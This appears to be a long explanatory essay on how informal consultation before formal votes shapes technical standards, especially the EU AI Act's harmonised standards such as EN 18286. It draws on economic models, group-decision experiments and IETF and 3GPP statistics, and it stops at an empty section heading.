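# How informal consultation before formal adoption shapes AI safety standards

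## What happens to a technical standard before it is voted on

A technical standard is a written agreement on how to make, test, describe or manage something. Some standards set exact specifications, such as the dimensions of freight containers. Others settle a conflict of interests, as does a standard on what a company must do about the risks of its AI systems. Standards bodies develop and publish these documents. The best known is ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. *Resilience in Technical Standardization* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023) describes it as a federation of national bodies, one per country, each with one vote. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC also have national bodies as members, from 34 countries.

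By the time a technical standard is voted on, somebody has written the text, others have argued over it, and a good part of the agreement may have been reached in phone calls, dinners and company meetings that nobody minuted. Informal pre-consultation means any attempt to reach agreement on a standard's content before formal adoption, outside the recorded meetings and votes. It can save a committee months of argument, but it can also leave people who were not consulted with very little to decide. This has become a practical matter for AI safety because EU law now attaches legal effects to AI standards, and the first of them took effect in October 2026.

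### Who writes standards

ISO depends on volunteers who come mainly from industry and pay their own travel and participation costs, according to Shamir-Borer's *The Evolution of Administrative Law-Type Principles, Mechanisms and Practices* (2006). Consultants, academics, officials and people from consumer groups or other civil society organisations also take part.

The relevant committee for the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, is JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. According to the European Commission, the committee's experts come from industry, society and academia. They join by applying to their national standards body. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and do not draft standards. Organisations with partner or liaison status can comment but not vote. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith counts 17 such organisations in JTC 21.

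Public money reduces the imbalance a little. The Commission reports that one EU programme, StandICT, has given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts on digital standards. That averages roughly €8,000 each, which covers some travel and perhaps a few weeks of work, while a large company can pay someone to work on standards full-time.

### One draft, from request to law

EN 18286 is a quality management standard for organisations that provide AI systems. It covers the procedures, responsibilities and records they use to comply with the AI Act. Its path towards adoption shows where the recorded stages begin and end.

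The Commission first asks the standards bodies for a standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) then require at least five national members to commit to the project before it can go ahead. A working group of experts, chaired by a convenor, writes the text. National bodies or observer organisations appoint the experts, but the experts serve in a personal capacity. The JTC 21 working group "Operational aspects" wrote the text of EN 18286.

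The convenor has to judge, with the group's agreement, whether the group has reached consensus. ISO defines consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The group must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but it doesn't have to be unanimous. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* adopts the same wording and lists three points at which consensus is measured: in the working group, at the close of the public enquiry and at the close of the formal vote. Only the last two involve counting. Consensus in the working group is a matter of judgement, and an opponent who has gone quiet, for whatever reason, no longer counts as sustained opposition.

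Once the full committee's chair also finds consensus, the draft goes to public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders may comment and countries cast a first vote. The enquiry lasts 12 weeks. For EN 18286, it ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith. Each country settles its position in a mirror committee, a national committee that follows the European one. CEN-CENELEC reminds outside organisations that hope to work only at European level that members form their opinions and decide their votes in the national bodies. CEN expects each national vote to reflect the balance of industry, authorities and civil society in that country. A country with no agreed position or no expertise should abstain, and abstentions are not counted.

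The timing of consultation within a country can also matter. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards institute's catalogue entry for the draft, gives the German public until 20 April 2026 to comment. That is almost three months after the European enquiry closed, so a comment sent in April would have missed the first European vote. Preparing the German version may explain the delay.

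After the enquiry, the committee decides what to do with each comment, and the final text goes to an eight-week formal vote, yes or no. In CEN, approval requires at least 55% of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must hold at least 65% of the population of all voting countries. No technical changes follow, apart from limited repairs to a deficient text. The ordinary rules let a committee skip this vote if the enquiry result was positive and the committee accepted no technical changes. For AI standards, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a positive enquiry alone would be enough to skip the vote and that comments would wait for the next version, as "an exceptional and temporary measure".

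EN 18286 seems to have had its formal vote anyway. CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists a vote closing on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, reports that the standard was adopted on 12 July and took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission had cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

A country's real decision comes earlier than this fairly open formal procedure suggests. CEN expects any member that voted yes at the enquiry to vote yes again in the final vote, unless the draft has changed substantially or the consultant who checks it against EU law has given a negative assessment. A member should also vote yes at the enquiry only if it could accept the draft with none of its comments adopted. A national delegation that wants to change the text therefore has a strong reason to do so before the enquiry opens, in the working group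 or in discussions around it.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's core protocols, does not decide by counting votes. Nottingham (2024), in *Consensus in Internet Standards*, points out that the IETF has no formal membership, so it cannot tell who would be entitled to vote. Instead, a working group's chair decides whether the group has "rough consensus", perhaps after asking people to hum for or against. A bare majority is not enough, and participants can appeal against the chair's finding. The method can produce real compromise. After a long dispute over how much the QUIC protocol should reveal to network operators, the two sides settled on a single optional signal that neither much liked. On HTTP/2, the group resolved a few stubborn questions by agreeing to abide by a coin flip. Nottingham also describes "consensus by exhaustion", in which the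 people who can stay longest win because everyone else has tired of waiting. The absence of votes removes one way of gaming a decision, but people who have the time and a salary to take part still have an advantage.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

EN 18286 is what the Commission calls a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard written at its request to support an EU law. Use of such standards is voluntary. But once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, a provider that complies with it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat the legal requirements the standard covers as met unless they can show otherwise. A provider that prefers its own method has the burden of proof and must argue from the text of the AI Act. Some will, but for most the standard is cheaper and safer, so a sentence in it can matter about as much as a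 sentence in the law.

From the day a European standards project starts, CEN and CENELEC members accept a "standstill", under which they may not publish a competing national standard. Once the European standard is adopted, they must publish it as a national standard and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it.

Similarly, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist and suit the purpose. Shamir-Borer explains why this makes participation more important. When only those who liked a standard adopted it, staying out of the drafting had few consequences. As standards become less voluntary, it becomes a bigger problem that taking part in the drafting still depends on who can afford to attend.

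### Five forms of informal pre-consultation

The simplest form of informal consultation is a private talk before a meeting. Japanese companies call this *nemawashi*. According to Japan Intercultural's *When you want them to do nemawashi*, gardeners used the word for preparing a tree's roots, section by section, before transplanting it. Japan Intercultural's *nemawashi Japanese consensus-building* explains how it works in an office. The person promoting a proposal works out whose opinion is likely to count, then meets those people individually or in very small groups until they all support it. The aim is persuasion, and the meeting that follows can pass without any open disagreement. In a standards committee, the editor, who maintains the draft text, might call the two national experts who objected last time and look for wording they can accept.

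If a country's final vote departs from the voting policy and causes a draft to fail, CEN requires the committee secretary to contact that country and discuss "their voting position in case a change is appropriate".

A large company can also coordinate its employees across national delegations. Suppose it has staff on the mirror committees of Germany, Ireland and Sweden. They agree on a position in an internal call, and each argues for it in their own committee. If they succeed, the European committee receives three national comments that look independent. Votes are counted by country, and the tally doesn't show that employees of one company argued for the same position in all three.

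Small drafting groups are more visible because everyone knows they exist. CEN and CENELEC allow informal "ad hoc groups" of appointed experts for preparatory tasks, usually around a committee meeting. In a typical case, discussion of a clause on human oversight stalls, and the convenor asks four volunteers to bring a new draft the next morning. The other members can still object, but they must now object to a finished paragraph that four colleagues are defending, while the meeting is behind schedule.

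A consortium, a group of companies that prepares specifications outside the formal bodies, can have a member submit its finished document to a standards committee as a proposal. ISO encourages proposers to include a first draft, and Shamir-Borer notes that if the committee accepts that draft, it may skip the preparatory stage, in which experts would otherwise define the technical scope. He calls the approval of outside texts "ISO-washing". CEN and CENELEC have a milder version, the workshop agreement. Under CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and/or CENELEC Workshop Agreements* (2024), any interested party may join the workshop, but the result reflects agreement only among identified individuals and organisations.

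Side meetings bring together a chosen group around the time of an official meeting, over dinner or in a spare room nearby. IETF participants have long held some of theirs in bars. A rule that CEN and CENELEC added in January 2026 may push more discussion into such settings. While a document is out for ballot or comment, the rule bars formal discussion of it at official meetings and the circulation of positions through official IT tools. The rule is presumably meant to keep the official process neutral, but it covers only official channels, so countries deciding their positions during those weeks would naturally compare views in private messages or over dinner.

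None of the five is improper in itself. CEN and CENELEC advise working group experts to know national positions in advance so that members do not reject the draft later, and learning those positions seems to require talking to people.

### What the WTO's principles cover

In 2000 the WTO's Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade adopted six principles for developing international standards. They are transparency; openness; impartiality and consensus; effectiveness and relevance; coherence; and the development dimension, which concerns the participation of poorer countries. ISO presents its own principles as a way of putting the WTO's into practice.

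Most of what the six principles require can be documented. Transparency means published notice of new work, access to drafts and time for written comments. Openness concerns who may join, and consensus concerns the procedure for reconciling views. Effectiveness and coherence concern whether a standard meets a need and avoids duplicating another. Impartiality is the broadest because it rules out favouring one supplier at any stage, but it too is secured through access to meetings, comments and documents. A body could therefore follow the letter of all six principles, and have records that showed no problem, even if a handful of firms had agreed the substance of a standard by telephone beforehand.

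### Capture, and influence that someone has earned

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define capture as the consistent or repeated turning of regulation away from the public interest and toward the interests of the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. To meet this deliberately demanding definition, an investigator needs a defensible account of the public interest, evidence of a shift away from it, and evidence that industry worked for that shift. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one, from weak capture, where the rule has lost some of its value but still does good.

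To an outsider, influence that comes from expertise can look identical to capture. Suppose a company's engineer persuades a working group to delete a test for AI systems. If the test gives meaningless results, deleting it improves the standard and also saves the company money. If the test works but is expensive, the public loses a useful test. One such deletion is a bad decision, but Carpenter and Moss use "capture" to mean a series of them that consistently favor the company, with the company pressing for each. Private consultation doesn't by itself show that capture has occurred, but it removes one check, because opponents who could have said whether the test worked may never hear the argument.

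### What each kind of evidence can see

When members settle an objection privately, almost no record of it remains. The objection never reaches the list of comments, the minutes show agreement, and a later reader cannot tell whether members were persuaded or didn't care. Failed talks are more visible because they can end in public disputes, appeals and lawsuits. Anyone relying on the surviving record will therefore probably overestimate how often informal deals fail and underestimate how many there are.

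Theory and laboratory experiments avoid the difficulty of observing private discussions in real committees. An experimenter can record every private message and compare groups with and without them, but the subjects are seldom engineers with employers and years of shared history. Committee statistics come from real standards work and record who wrote each document, whom they worked for, and how long adoption took. They can show that well-connected authors succeed more often, but not what anyone said to whom. Nor does that pattern prove that connections cause success, because a skilled author may be both well connected and right.

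Observers and participants have seen informal consultation firsthand, but only the parts they were present for, and they have loyalties and faulty memories. Case histories put events in order and can link a private meeting to a changed clause, but historians tend to choose dramatic cases. Court files and company archives provide the closest thing to a record of the private conversations, since a judge can compel a firm to hand over letters it never meant to publish. However, they cover only the industries that somebody sued, and often emerge decades late.

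Documents from current AI rule-making have the opposite strengths. They are recent and bear directly on AI, but they are largely what institutions chose to release, and CEN and CENELEC advise against sharing working documents outside the bodies that cooperate in their work. In a notice of 27 November 2026, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission for more openness about how these standards are developed. By then, EN 18286 had been in force for six weeks.

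## What theory and laboratory experiments predict about private persuasion

Private conversations leave few records, but economists can work out what someone seeking a committee's approval would gain from them. Caillaud and Tirole, in *Consensus Building* (2007), call this person the sponsor. The sponsor might be a company that wants its testing method in a standard, and its main decision is whom to talk to first. The working-paper version mentions standard-setting organisations as one case, alongside company boards, academic departments and a child who asks one parent before the other.

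### Whom to persuade first

In the model, each committee member will either gain or lose from the proposal, but nobody, including the sponsor, knows in advance which. The sponsor benefits from approval either way. The sponsor has a detailed report and decides who gets it and in what order. A member who studies the report learns whether the proposal would be good for them, but studying it takes effort, such as a week of an engineer's time. In the basic version, the proposal passes only if every member votes for it.

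A member who hasn't seen the report votes yes if the expected gain is at least as large as the expected loss. If the possible gain is G and the possible loss is L, the chance of gaining must be at least L/(G + L), which is one half when the two are equal. Caillaud and Tirole call members above this threshold allies and those below it opponents. A "mellow" opponent would study the report if offered it. A "hard-core" opponent thinks a gain is too unlikely to justify reading it, and a "champion" is confident enough to vote yes without reading it. If gain and loss are both 1 and studying costs 0.1, hard-core opponents have less than a 10% chance of gaining and champions have at least a 90% chance.

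Whenever a member reads the report, the sponsor risks that member discovering they would lose from the proposal. If all the members are allies, the sponsor therefore shows the report to nobody, even though some of them would have liked to see it. If there is an opponent, the sponsor looks for one member whose approval after reading the report will persuade the others. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade. It works only if the members have similar interests, so that good news for one member is good news for the others. If their interests are unrelated, the others learn nothing from one member's approval. If their interests conflict, that approval gives the others a reason to be suspicious, as when a consumer group hears how much manufacturers like a draft.

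Caillaud and Tirole model a committee whose members can be ranked from most to least favourable, where anything that benefits one member also benefits everyone more favourable. In a larger committee of this kind, the sponsor of a proposal should take its report to the most favourable member who would still bother to read it and whose approval would sway enough votes. This is usually not the member whose vote decides the outcome. A champion's approval would not sway the others, because everyone knows the champion would have approved anyway.

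Adding people with a veto can even help the sponsor. Suppose half of all potential members are mellow opponents with a 40% chance of gaining from the proposal, and the other half are hard-core opponents who would follow a mellow opponent's informed approval. By Caillaud and Tirole's formula, one member picked at random approves 20% of the time, while two who must both agree approve 30% of the time, because the sponsor has two chances to find someone who will read the proposal. So giving consumer groups more seats on a standards committee doesn't necessarily make the committee harder to persuade, and the effect depends on whether the new members do their own reading.

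### When the trusted reader works for the sponsor

In an illustrative example not taken from Caillaud and Tirole, members A and B each gain 1 from a proposal that is good for them and lose 1 from one that is bad for them. A has a 0.5 chance of gaining. B's chance is 0.7 if A gains and 0.1 if A doesn't, or 0.4 overall. On these odds alone, B expects 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and rejects the proposal.

If A studies the proposal and approves it, B can infer that A gains. This raises B's own chance of gaining to 0.7, for an expected gain of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so B accepts without reading the report. The sponsor does best this way, getting approval 50% of the time by giving the report to A, compared with 40% by giving it to B and 35% if both read it. Before A reads the report, B's expected gain from this arrangement is only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, compared with 0.4, minus the cost of studying, if B read the report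 instead.

Suppose instead that A secretly works for the sponsor and always approves. A's approval now contains no information, so B's chance of gaining is still 0.4. But B doesn't know this, accepts as before, and loses 0.2 on average. B reasoned correctly from a false belief about whom A works for.

If B knows that some members have hidden ties but not which ones, B should still accept proposals A approves in this example, as long as the chance that A has such ties is below one half. At 25%, B gains 0.1 per proposal on average. If members had to disclose their ties, B could ignore approvals from members tied to the sponsor and would gain 0.15. Above one half, B should stop trusting anyone's approval, so even an independent A can't persuade B. Disclosure therefore also helps honest members and sponsors with good proposals, because other people's hidden ties could otherwise keep them from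 persuading B.

What members disclose matters because B needs to know whether A would have approved the report regardless of its contents. Knowing A's employer may not be enough if A is a consultant with a client. The same problem arises when one company's staff coordinate their comments across national committees. Disclosure also doesn't tell B whether the proposal is good, so someone without ties still has to study it.

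Caillaud and Tirole rule out bribes and assume that everyone knows how favourable each member is likely to be, so their model doesn't cover a secret employee. But they show that a sponsor can benefit from hiding who has read the report. For example, two members might each have a 40% chance of gaining from a proposal, rising to 70% if the other gains. If the sponsor openly asks one of them to study the report, the proposal passes 40% of the time. The sponsor can do better by acting secretly, asking one member at random to study the report in 71% of cases and neither member in the other 29%. A member asked to approve the proposal without reading the report then agrees, believing that the other has probably studied it. The proposal passes 57% of the time, and in half of those cases nobody has read the report.

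The trick fails if the two members talk before the vote and find out that neither has looked. Talking privately among themselves can therefore protect members from a sponsor's private persuasion. CEN and CENELEC's rule against formal discussion of a document during its ballot removes one chance for members to compare what they know, just when they would need it.

The model gives little support for banning private approaches. If the members are alike, or if a gain is larger than a loss, the members never benefit from stopping the sponsor from talking to one of them. They would prefer more communication, and might want a right to see the report. That right would have limits, because a reluctant sponsor can explain the report badly or give the reader too much detail.

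This model has only one sponsor, a truthful report and a fixed proposal. In a real committee, members can amend the text, and there is often an organised opponent with its own evidence. Someone who phones a critic before a meeting may learn that a clause is wrong and fix it. The model leaves out this chance to correct mistakes, which is probably the best argument for informal pre-consultation.

### Waiting for the other side to give up

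Standards committees often have to choose between two rival proposals, each backed by a company that has already invested in it. In *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (1988), Farrell and Saloner compared two ways of settling on one. In a committee, the companies negotiate before either commits, while in a market one company commits first and hopes the other will follow. The committee is slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and it does better overall even after accounting for the value of speed. Farrell and Saloner also found that the committee works even better when companies can also go ahead on their own.

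These results concern compatibility standards, which make products work together. Companies want to agree on these standards because they lose sales without them. When a committee fails to agree on a safety standard, much of the harm may fall on people outside the committee.

In the 1988 model, negotiation could not pick out a better proposal, so an immediate coin toss would have been more efficient. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) adds differences in quality. Each of two companies knows the quality of its own proposal but not of its rival's. They can't compromise or pay each other, so they argue until one concedes, which economists call a war of attrition. Both benefit from the winning proposal in proportion to its quality, but the winner gets a larger share.

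A company with a better proposal gains more from winning, so it holds out longer and its proposal wins. Holding out reveals which proposal is better, but it delays agreement. The companies can't find out by asking each other, because each would praise its own proposal to get the winner's share. If the winner and loser gained the same amount, they could tell the truth and settle immediately.

How long they wait depends on their "vested interest", meaning how much more the winner gets than the loser. The table applies Farrell and Simcoe's formulas to an illustrative case in which each proposal's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each entry is the average quality of the chosen proposal, reduced to account for the time lost.

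| Winner's payoff compared with loser's | Wait until one side concedes | Toss a coin at once | Wait, then let a neutral party toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Twice as much | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Three times as much | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

With strong vested interests, waiting for consensus is worse than choosing blindly. The last column assumes that the neutral party steps in at the best moment. This party needs no technical knowledge, because the weakest proposals have dropped out by then. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that a government agency could play this role by setting a deadline and making the choice itself if the industry has not agreed by then. A large customer or a neutral committee member with the deciding vote could also play this role.

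Holding more meetings probably wouldn't help much, because in the model the companies find out who has the better proposal by making each other wait, and this takes a certain amount of costly delay. Farrell and Simcoe instead recommend reducing what is at stake, for instance by starting before companies have committed themselves to a design, or by requiring patent owners to license on reasonable terms. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (2011) cites Simcoe's data on the IETF, where delays grew as the internet became commercial. But a committee that starts early knows less about which proposal will work. Committees can also leave disputed points optional, which gets a document out sooner but settles less.

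Private talks can shorten the wait if they lead to a deal that the model excludes. For example, one company might drop its objection in return for the other's support in a different committee. The standard would then be adopted sooner, but without anyone learning which proposal was better. Farrell and Simcoe also point out that payments between companies could break competition law and encourage companies to submit weak proposals in the hope of being paid to withdraw them.

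The better proposal wins in this model only because a company's willingness to wait depends solely on its proposal's quality. Farrell and Simcoe concede that other things could matter. Small firms often want a standard sooner than large ones do, so large firms may win by waiting, much as in Nottingham's "consensus by exhaustion". The model also assumes that both companies prefer either proposal to no standard at all. An AI developer that would rather have no required safety test loses nothing by holding out. Its patience is then evidence only that it dislikes the standard. This is probably the biggest obstacle to applying the model to AI safety.

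Delay can also give a committee time to gather evidence. In *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues model a committee that keeps collecting information until enough members are ready to vote for one of two options. Deliberation takes longer and decisions are more accurate when members' preferences vary more or the voting rule is closer to unanimity. Simple majority rule is more vulnerable to impatient members. It is hard to tell from a slow committee's timetable whether its members are learning or waiting for somebody to give in.

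### Groups that overlook what only one member knows

All these models assume that people draw sensible conclusions from what they know. Stasser and Titus, in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), tested whether groups pool what their members know. Groups of four psychology students chose between three imaginary candidates for student body president, each described by 16 facts. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each, while all three had four bad points.

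In some groups, every member read all the facts. In the others, each member read only two of A's good points but all of A's bad ones, and a more flattering selection about a rival. Each member got a different two good points, so the group could recover all eight by sharing what they had read. The students knew that others might have facts they lacked.

Only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information chose candidate A, compared with 83% of the 18 groups in which everyone had read everything. Discussion seems to have reinforced the views people arrived with. Afterwards they remembered more good points about the winner, most of which they had all read beforehand. A candidate who started with majority or unanimous support won in 30 of 31 groups. When one candidate started with two supporters and the other two had one each, the leader won in 13 of 16 groups.

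Stasser and Titus expected groups to share more information if their members disagreed at the start, so they gave some groups information that split them between the two weaker candidates, but this didn't help. All seven groups that chose A despite having information divided among their members had at least two members who already preferred A.

This suggests that a standards committee's decisions depend heavily on what members think when they arrive. A company that briefs several members in advance can give them the same facts and the same early preference, which would tend to dominate the meeting even if nobody says anything false. If only one test engineer knows that a method fails on certain systems, that engineer may never bring it up, or may mention it once to no effect. This is an inference from how the groups behaved, because the experiment didn't include a company briefing members.

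A later study, *Information pooling* (1998), supports the basic finding. Winquist and Larson asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups again spent more time on facts that everyone had, but only how much they discussed unshared facts affected the quality of their decisions. Discussing what everyone has already read may therefore not improve a draft.

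Familiarity among members can help a group use information that only one of them has. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. When everyone had all the clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to identify the culprit, but when each critical clue was known to only one member, groups did best if at least two members knew each other. People who have worked together may find it easier to raise something that nobody else knows. This is a point in favour of the dinners and phone calls through which committee members get to know each other, although the same friendships could help a sponsor.

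### Open talk and private talk before a vote

Goeree and Yariv, in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011), had groups make decisions under simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, with and without discussion beforehand. Some groups had common interests and others conflicting ones. The voting rule made a large difference to the outcome when there was no discussion, but discussion shrank that difference considerably and improved efficiency under every rule. If this carries over to standards bodies, reformers who concentrate on voting thresholds are focusing on something less important than the discussion before the vote. But messages in these groups were public, so the experiment shows the value of discussion that everyone can hear.

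Grillos's *Deliberation improves collective decisions* also found a benefit from discussion, in an experiment in Kenya rather than in the usual university laboratory.

*Deliberative structures and their impact on voting behavior under social conflict* (Brandts, Gerhards and Mechtenberg, 2018) reports the closest test of private talk. Six players voted on three policies. Three of the players each received a hint, correct 70% of the time, about which of two situations they were in, and the other three received none. In one situation, informed and uninformed players wanted the same policy. In the other, the informed players wanted a policy that paid them 20 and the uninformed players 10, while the uninformed players preferred one that paid them 20 and the informed players nothing.

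This gave the informed players a reason to lie. Each could expect 15 if they convinced the others that there was no conflict, but only 10 if they honestly announced one, because each side would then vote for its own favourite and the vote would tie. But the uninformed players can work this out too, and once they stop believing what they hear, even honest reports are useless. The same loss of trust occurs in the example of A and B, where too many hidden ties make honest approval worthless.

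Brandts and colleagues compared four arrangements: no communication, open chat among all six players, public messages from the informed players only, and a private chat among the informed players followed by their public messages. They predicted that open chat would produce the best results, followed by public messages alone. They expected a private chat to make the informed players think of themselves as a separate group, so that the results would be no better than with no communication. The outcomes largely matched these predictions. However, the groups with a private chat had one minute for it and one minute for public messages, while the other chats lasted two minutes. The shorter public stage could account for part of the difference.

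Talking before a group decision doesn't always help, and its effect depends on who can hear it. Brandts and colleagues describe an experiment by Pronin and Woon (2017), in which players divided a budget between themselves and a public good. When players could exchange private messages before the public discussion, they gave too little to the public good. Brandts and colleagues also cite Buechel and Mechtenberg (2017), who found that talk through social networks before a vote can make the result worse even when everyone wants the same thing.

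### From students to standards committees

A standards committee differs from these groups in ways that could make it better or worse at pooling what its members know. Its experts have months to read a draft, they can put objections in writing, and many of them know each other. These differences should help, so a gap as large as 83% against 18% would be surprising. Stasser and Titus also arranged the facts to be as misleading as possible, and a real committee's information is unlikely to favor the wrong option so strongly.

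The students choosing a president, however, overlooked facts they had no reason to hide. A company's expert may know about a failed test and have instructions to keep quiet about it, and more time or familiarity won't change that. Committee members also meet again, so unlike people in a two-minute chat, they can punish someone who misled them or return a favour years later.

None of these experiments tested Caillaud and Tirole's main prediction, that a sponsor will go to a friendly but credible member and let that member's approval persuade the rest. Testing it would require giving one person a report and letting them choose whom to show it to. Brandts and colleagues come closest, but their informed players were a group with a shared interest talking among themselves, which seems more like a company call before a meeting than a private conversation with someone on the other side.

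## Statistics from internet and mobile-phone standards committees

In Farrell and Simcoe's model, disputes last longer when winning is worth more. The IETF is a good place to test this prediction because it publishes its drafts and archives its mailing lists, and because its committees were at work while the internet turned from a research network into a business during the 1990s. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, reports that people from private companies made up about half of IETF participants in 1993 and more than 80% by 2001.

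### Commercial interest and delay at the IETF

Simcoe measured commercial interest in each working group by what he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of email domains on the group's mailing list over the previous year that belonged to companies.

Companies may be drawn to difficult technologies that would take a long time to standardise anyway, so simply comparing groups with many and few companies would be misleading. Simcoe therefore compared standards with the informational and experimental documents that IETF working groups also publish. These documents go through the same review but don't get the IETF's endorsement, and nobody has to comply with them, so companies have much less reason to fight over them. A slow chair or a hard subject should delay both kinds of document, but fighting over whose technology wins should delay only the standards.

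His main calculation covers 1,166 published documents first submitted between 1993 and 2002, of which 773 were standards. For each additional percentage point of company participation, the gap between standards and the other documents grew by 7.8 days. Company participation rose by 30 points over the period, so by this estimate commercialisation added almost eight months to a process that took about two years on average.

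Slower standards account for only part of this gap. In the same calculation, each additional point of company participation was associated with standards coming out 4.5 days later and the comparison documents 3.3 days sooner. The full 7.8 days is the right figure if the comparison documents are a good guide to how fast standards would have moved without any conflict. If they aren't, 4.5 days is safer, which comes to about four and a half months in total.

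The comparison also has a weakness that Simcoe discusses at length. Authors can give up on a controversial standard and publish it as an informational document instead. One proposal went through 48 revisions as a standard before its authors made this switch. To allow for such cases, Simcoe looked at how often the first draft used formal requirement words such as "MUST", which suggest that the authors originally intended a standard. This raised the estimate to 12.3 days per point, with a wide margin of error. Comparing only documents from the same working group lowered it to 5.4 days. The size of the effect is uncertain, but all these estimates are positive.

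The effect was largest for applications and transport protocols, where innovation was fastest and new standards threatened companies' existing investments. This supports Simcoe's explanation that companies were fighting over who would profit. He expects similar conflicts in other kinds of rule-making, including certification programmes and codes of conduct, although the result might be poor compliance or competing rules instead of delay.

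The extra months may have been useful. In earlier drafts of the paper, Simcoe found that standards that took longer were cited more often, but this could be because people argue longer about important standards.

### More email and fewer documents

The IETF continued to slow down after Simcoe's data end. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) covers 8,711 IETF and related documents and 2.4 million emails. The typical time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 days in 2020. The 2001 figure may be a little low, since Simcoe's averages for documents first submitted in 1999 and 2000 range from 652 to 930 days.

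Commercialisation probably explains only a small part of this later increase. Company participation was already above 80% in 2001, so it could rise by at most 20 points. At 7.8 days per point, that would add at most 156 days, less than a quarter of the increase. Simcoe found signs that the effect of each point was growing, so the true share could be larger. But McQuistin and colleagues found that newer documents contain more requirements and depend on more earlier documents, which would slow even a committee whose members all agreed.

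They also found that Huawei and Google gained influence while Nokia and Microsoft lost it, and that a growing share of authors came from Europe and Asia. So the leading companies at the IETF can change, at least over two decades. But counting authors can miss some of a company's influence, because it can shape a document without any of its employees being named on the front page.

It is harder to establish whether well-connected people get their drafts accepted more often. McQuistin and colleagues built a statistical model of success, which they defined as people using a protocol after publication. Documents that built on existing work and had well-defined requirements did better. This finding is useful to authors, but the model leaves out drafts that the committees never published, and influence over a committee matters most for those.

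In Simcoe's data, 42% of the 2,601 drafts revised at least once had an author who had chaired a working group. The share was only slightly higher, at 46%, among the published standards in his main calculation.

### Clubs outside the mobile-phone committees

Better evidence on outside contacts comes from the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), an alliance of regional standards bodies that has written specifications for mobile networks since 1998. *Clubs and Standards* (Leiponen, 2005) describes how 3GPP members also formed and joined dozens of other groups, such as the Bluetooth Special Interest Group and the UMTS Forum. In 2002, Motorola belonged to more than 30 organisations besides 3GPP. Taking part in a single organisation could cost millions of dollars a year in fees, travel and staff.

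3GPP's rules give companies a reason to find allies early. A company that wants the committees to work on a new feature needs at least three other members to support the proposal before it can go on the agenda, which makes some informal consultation compulsory. According to the chief technology officer of ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, this requirement keeps the programme from filling up with proposals that have little chance of success. Once a specification is at least 80% complete and the committee has approved the draft, anyone who wants to change it must submit a formal change request.

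Few members used these opportunities. 3GPP had more than 300 members in 2000, but only 58 companies joined a coalition supporting a new feature that year. Leiponen thinks most of the others came to learn where the technology was going. Leadership was also concentrated, with Nokia, Motorola, Ericsson and the Japanese operator NTT together holding 21 of the 52 chair and vice-chair posts in August 2000.

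Leiponen studied whether companies with more outside memberships had more influence inside 3GPP. She collected data on 122 companies, about half the membership, and counted how many consortia, industry associations and other standards bodies each belonged to in 2000, which averaged four. She compared these counts with three measures of influence in 2001 and 2002, allowing for company size, patents, private alliances, industry and region. The table converts her estimates into the change in influence associated with one more membership. "Related" groups had formal ties to 3GPP, while "unrelated" groups sometimes worked on competing technologies.

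| Measure of influence | Any outside group | Related group | Unrelated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to other companies through coalitions for new features | +17.5 | +9.2 (uncertain) | +25.8 |
| Posts as chair or vice-chair | +25% | +42% | +9% (uncertain) |
| Share of the company's own change requests approved | +10 points | +14 points | +6 points (uncertain) |

These differences are large, given that the average company had 67 coalition links. Each additional membership was associated with about as many more links as two additional declarations of essential patents. The figures for links and change requests somewhat overstate the average change, because many companies had zero on these measures and the statistical method estimates an underlying tendency rather than actual counts.

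The margins of error are wide enough that membership in related and unrelated groups could have the same effect. Leiponen suggests, however, that contacts in unrelated groups give a company political weight when it builds coalitions, while contacts in related groups help it win chairs and get changes approved.

Chairs are supposed to be fair, and Leiponen's interviewees said that members chose them for their social skills as well as their expertise. She argues that a chair can still subtly steer the work in their employer's favor. However, she uses chair posts as a sign of influence in her calculations and doesn't test whether a company gets more of what it wants once its employee becomes chair.

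Companies such as IBM and HP, which came to mobile telephony from computing, did much worse on all three measures than their other characteristics would predict. They had plenty of engineers and patents, so this may show how much established relationships mattered. But they may also have cared less about the details of phone networks.

### Does contact bring influence, or do active companies have both?

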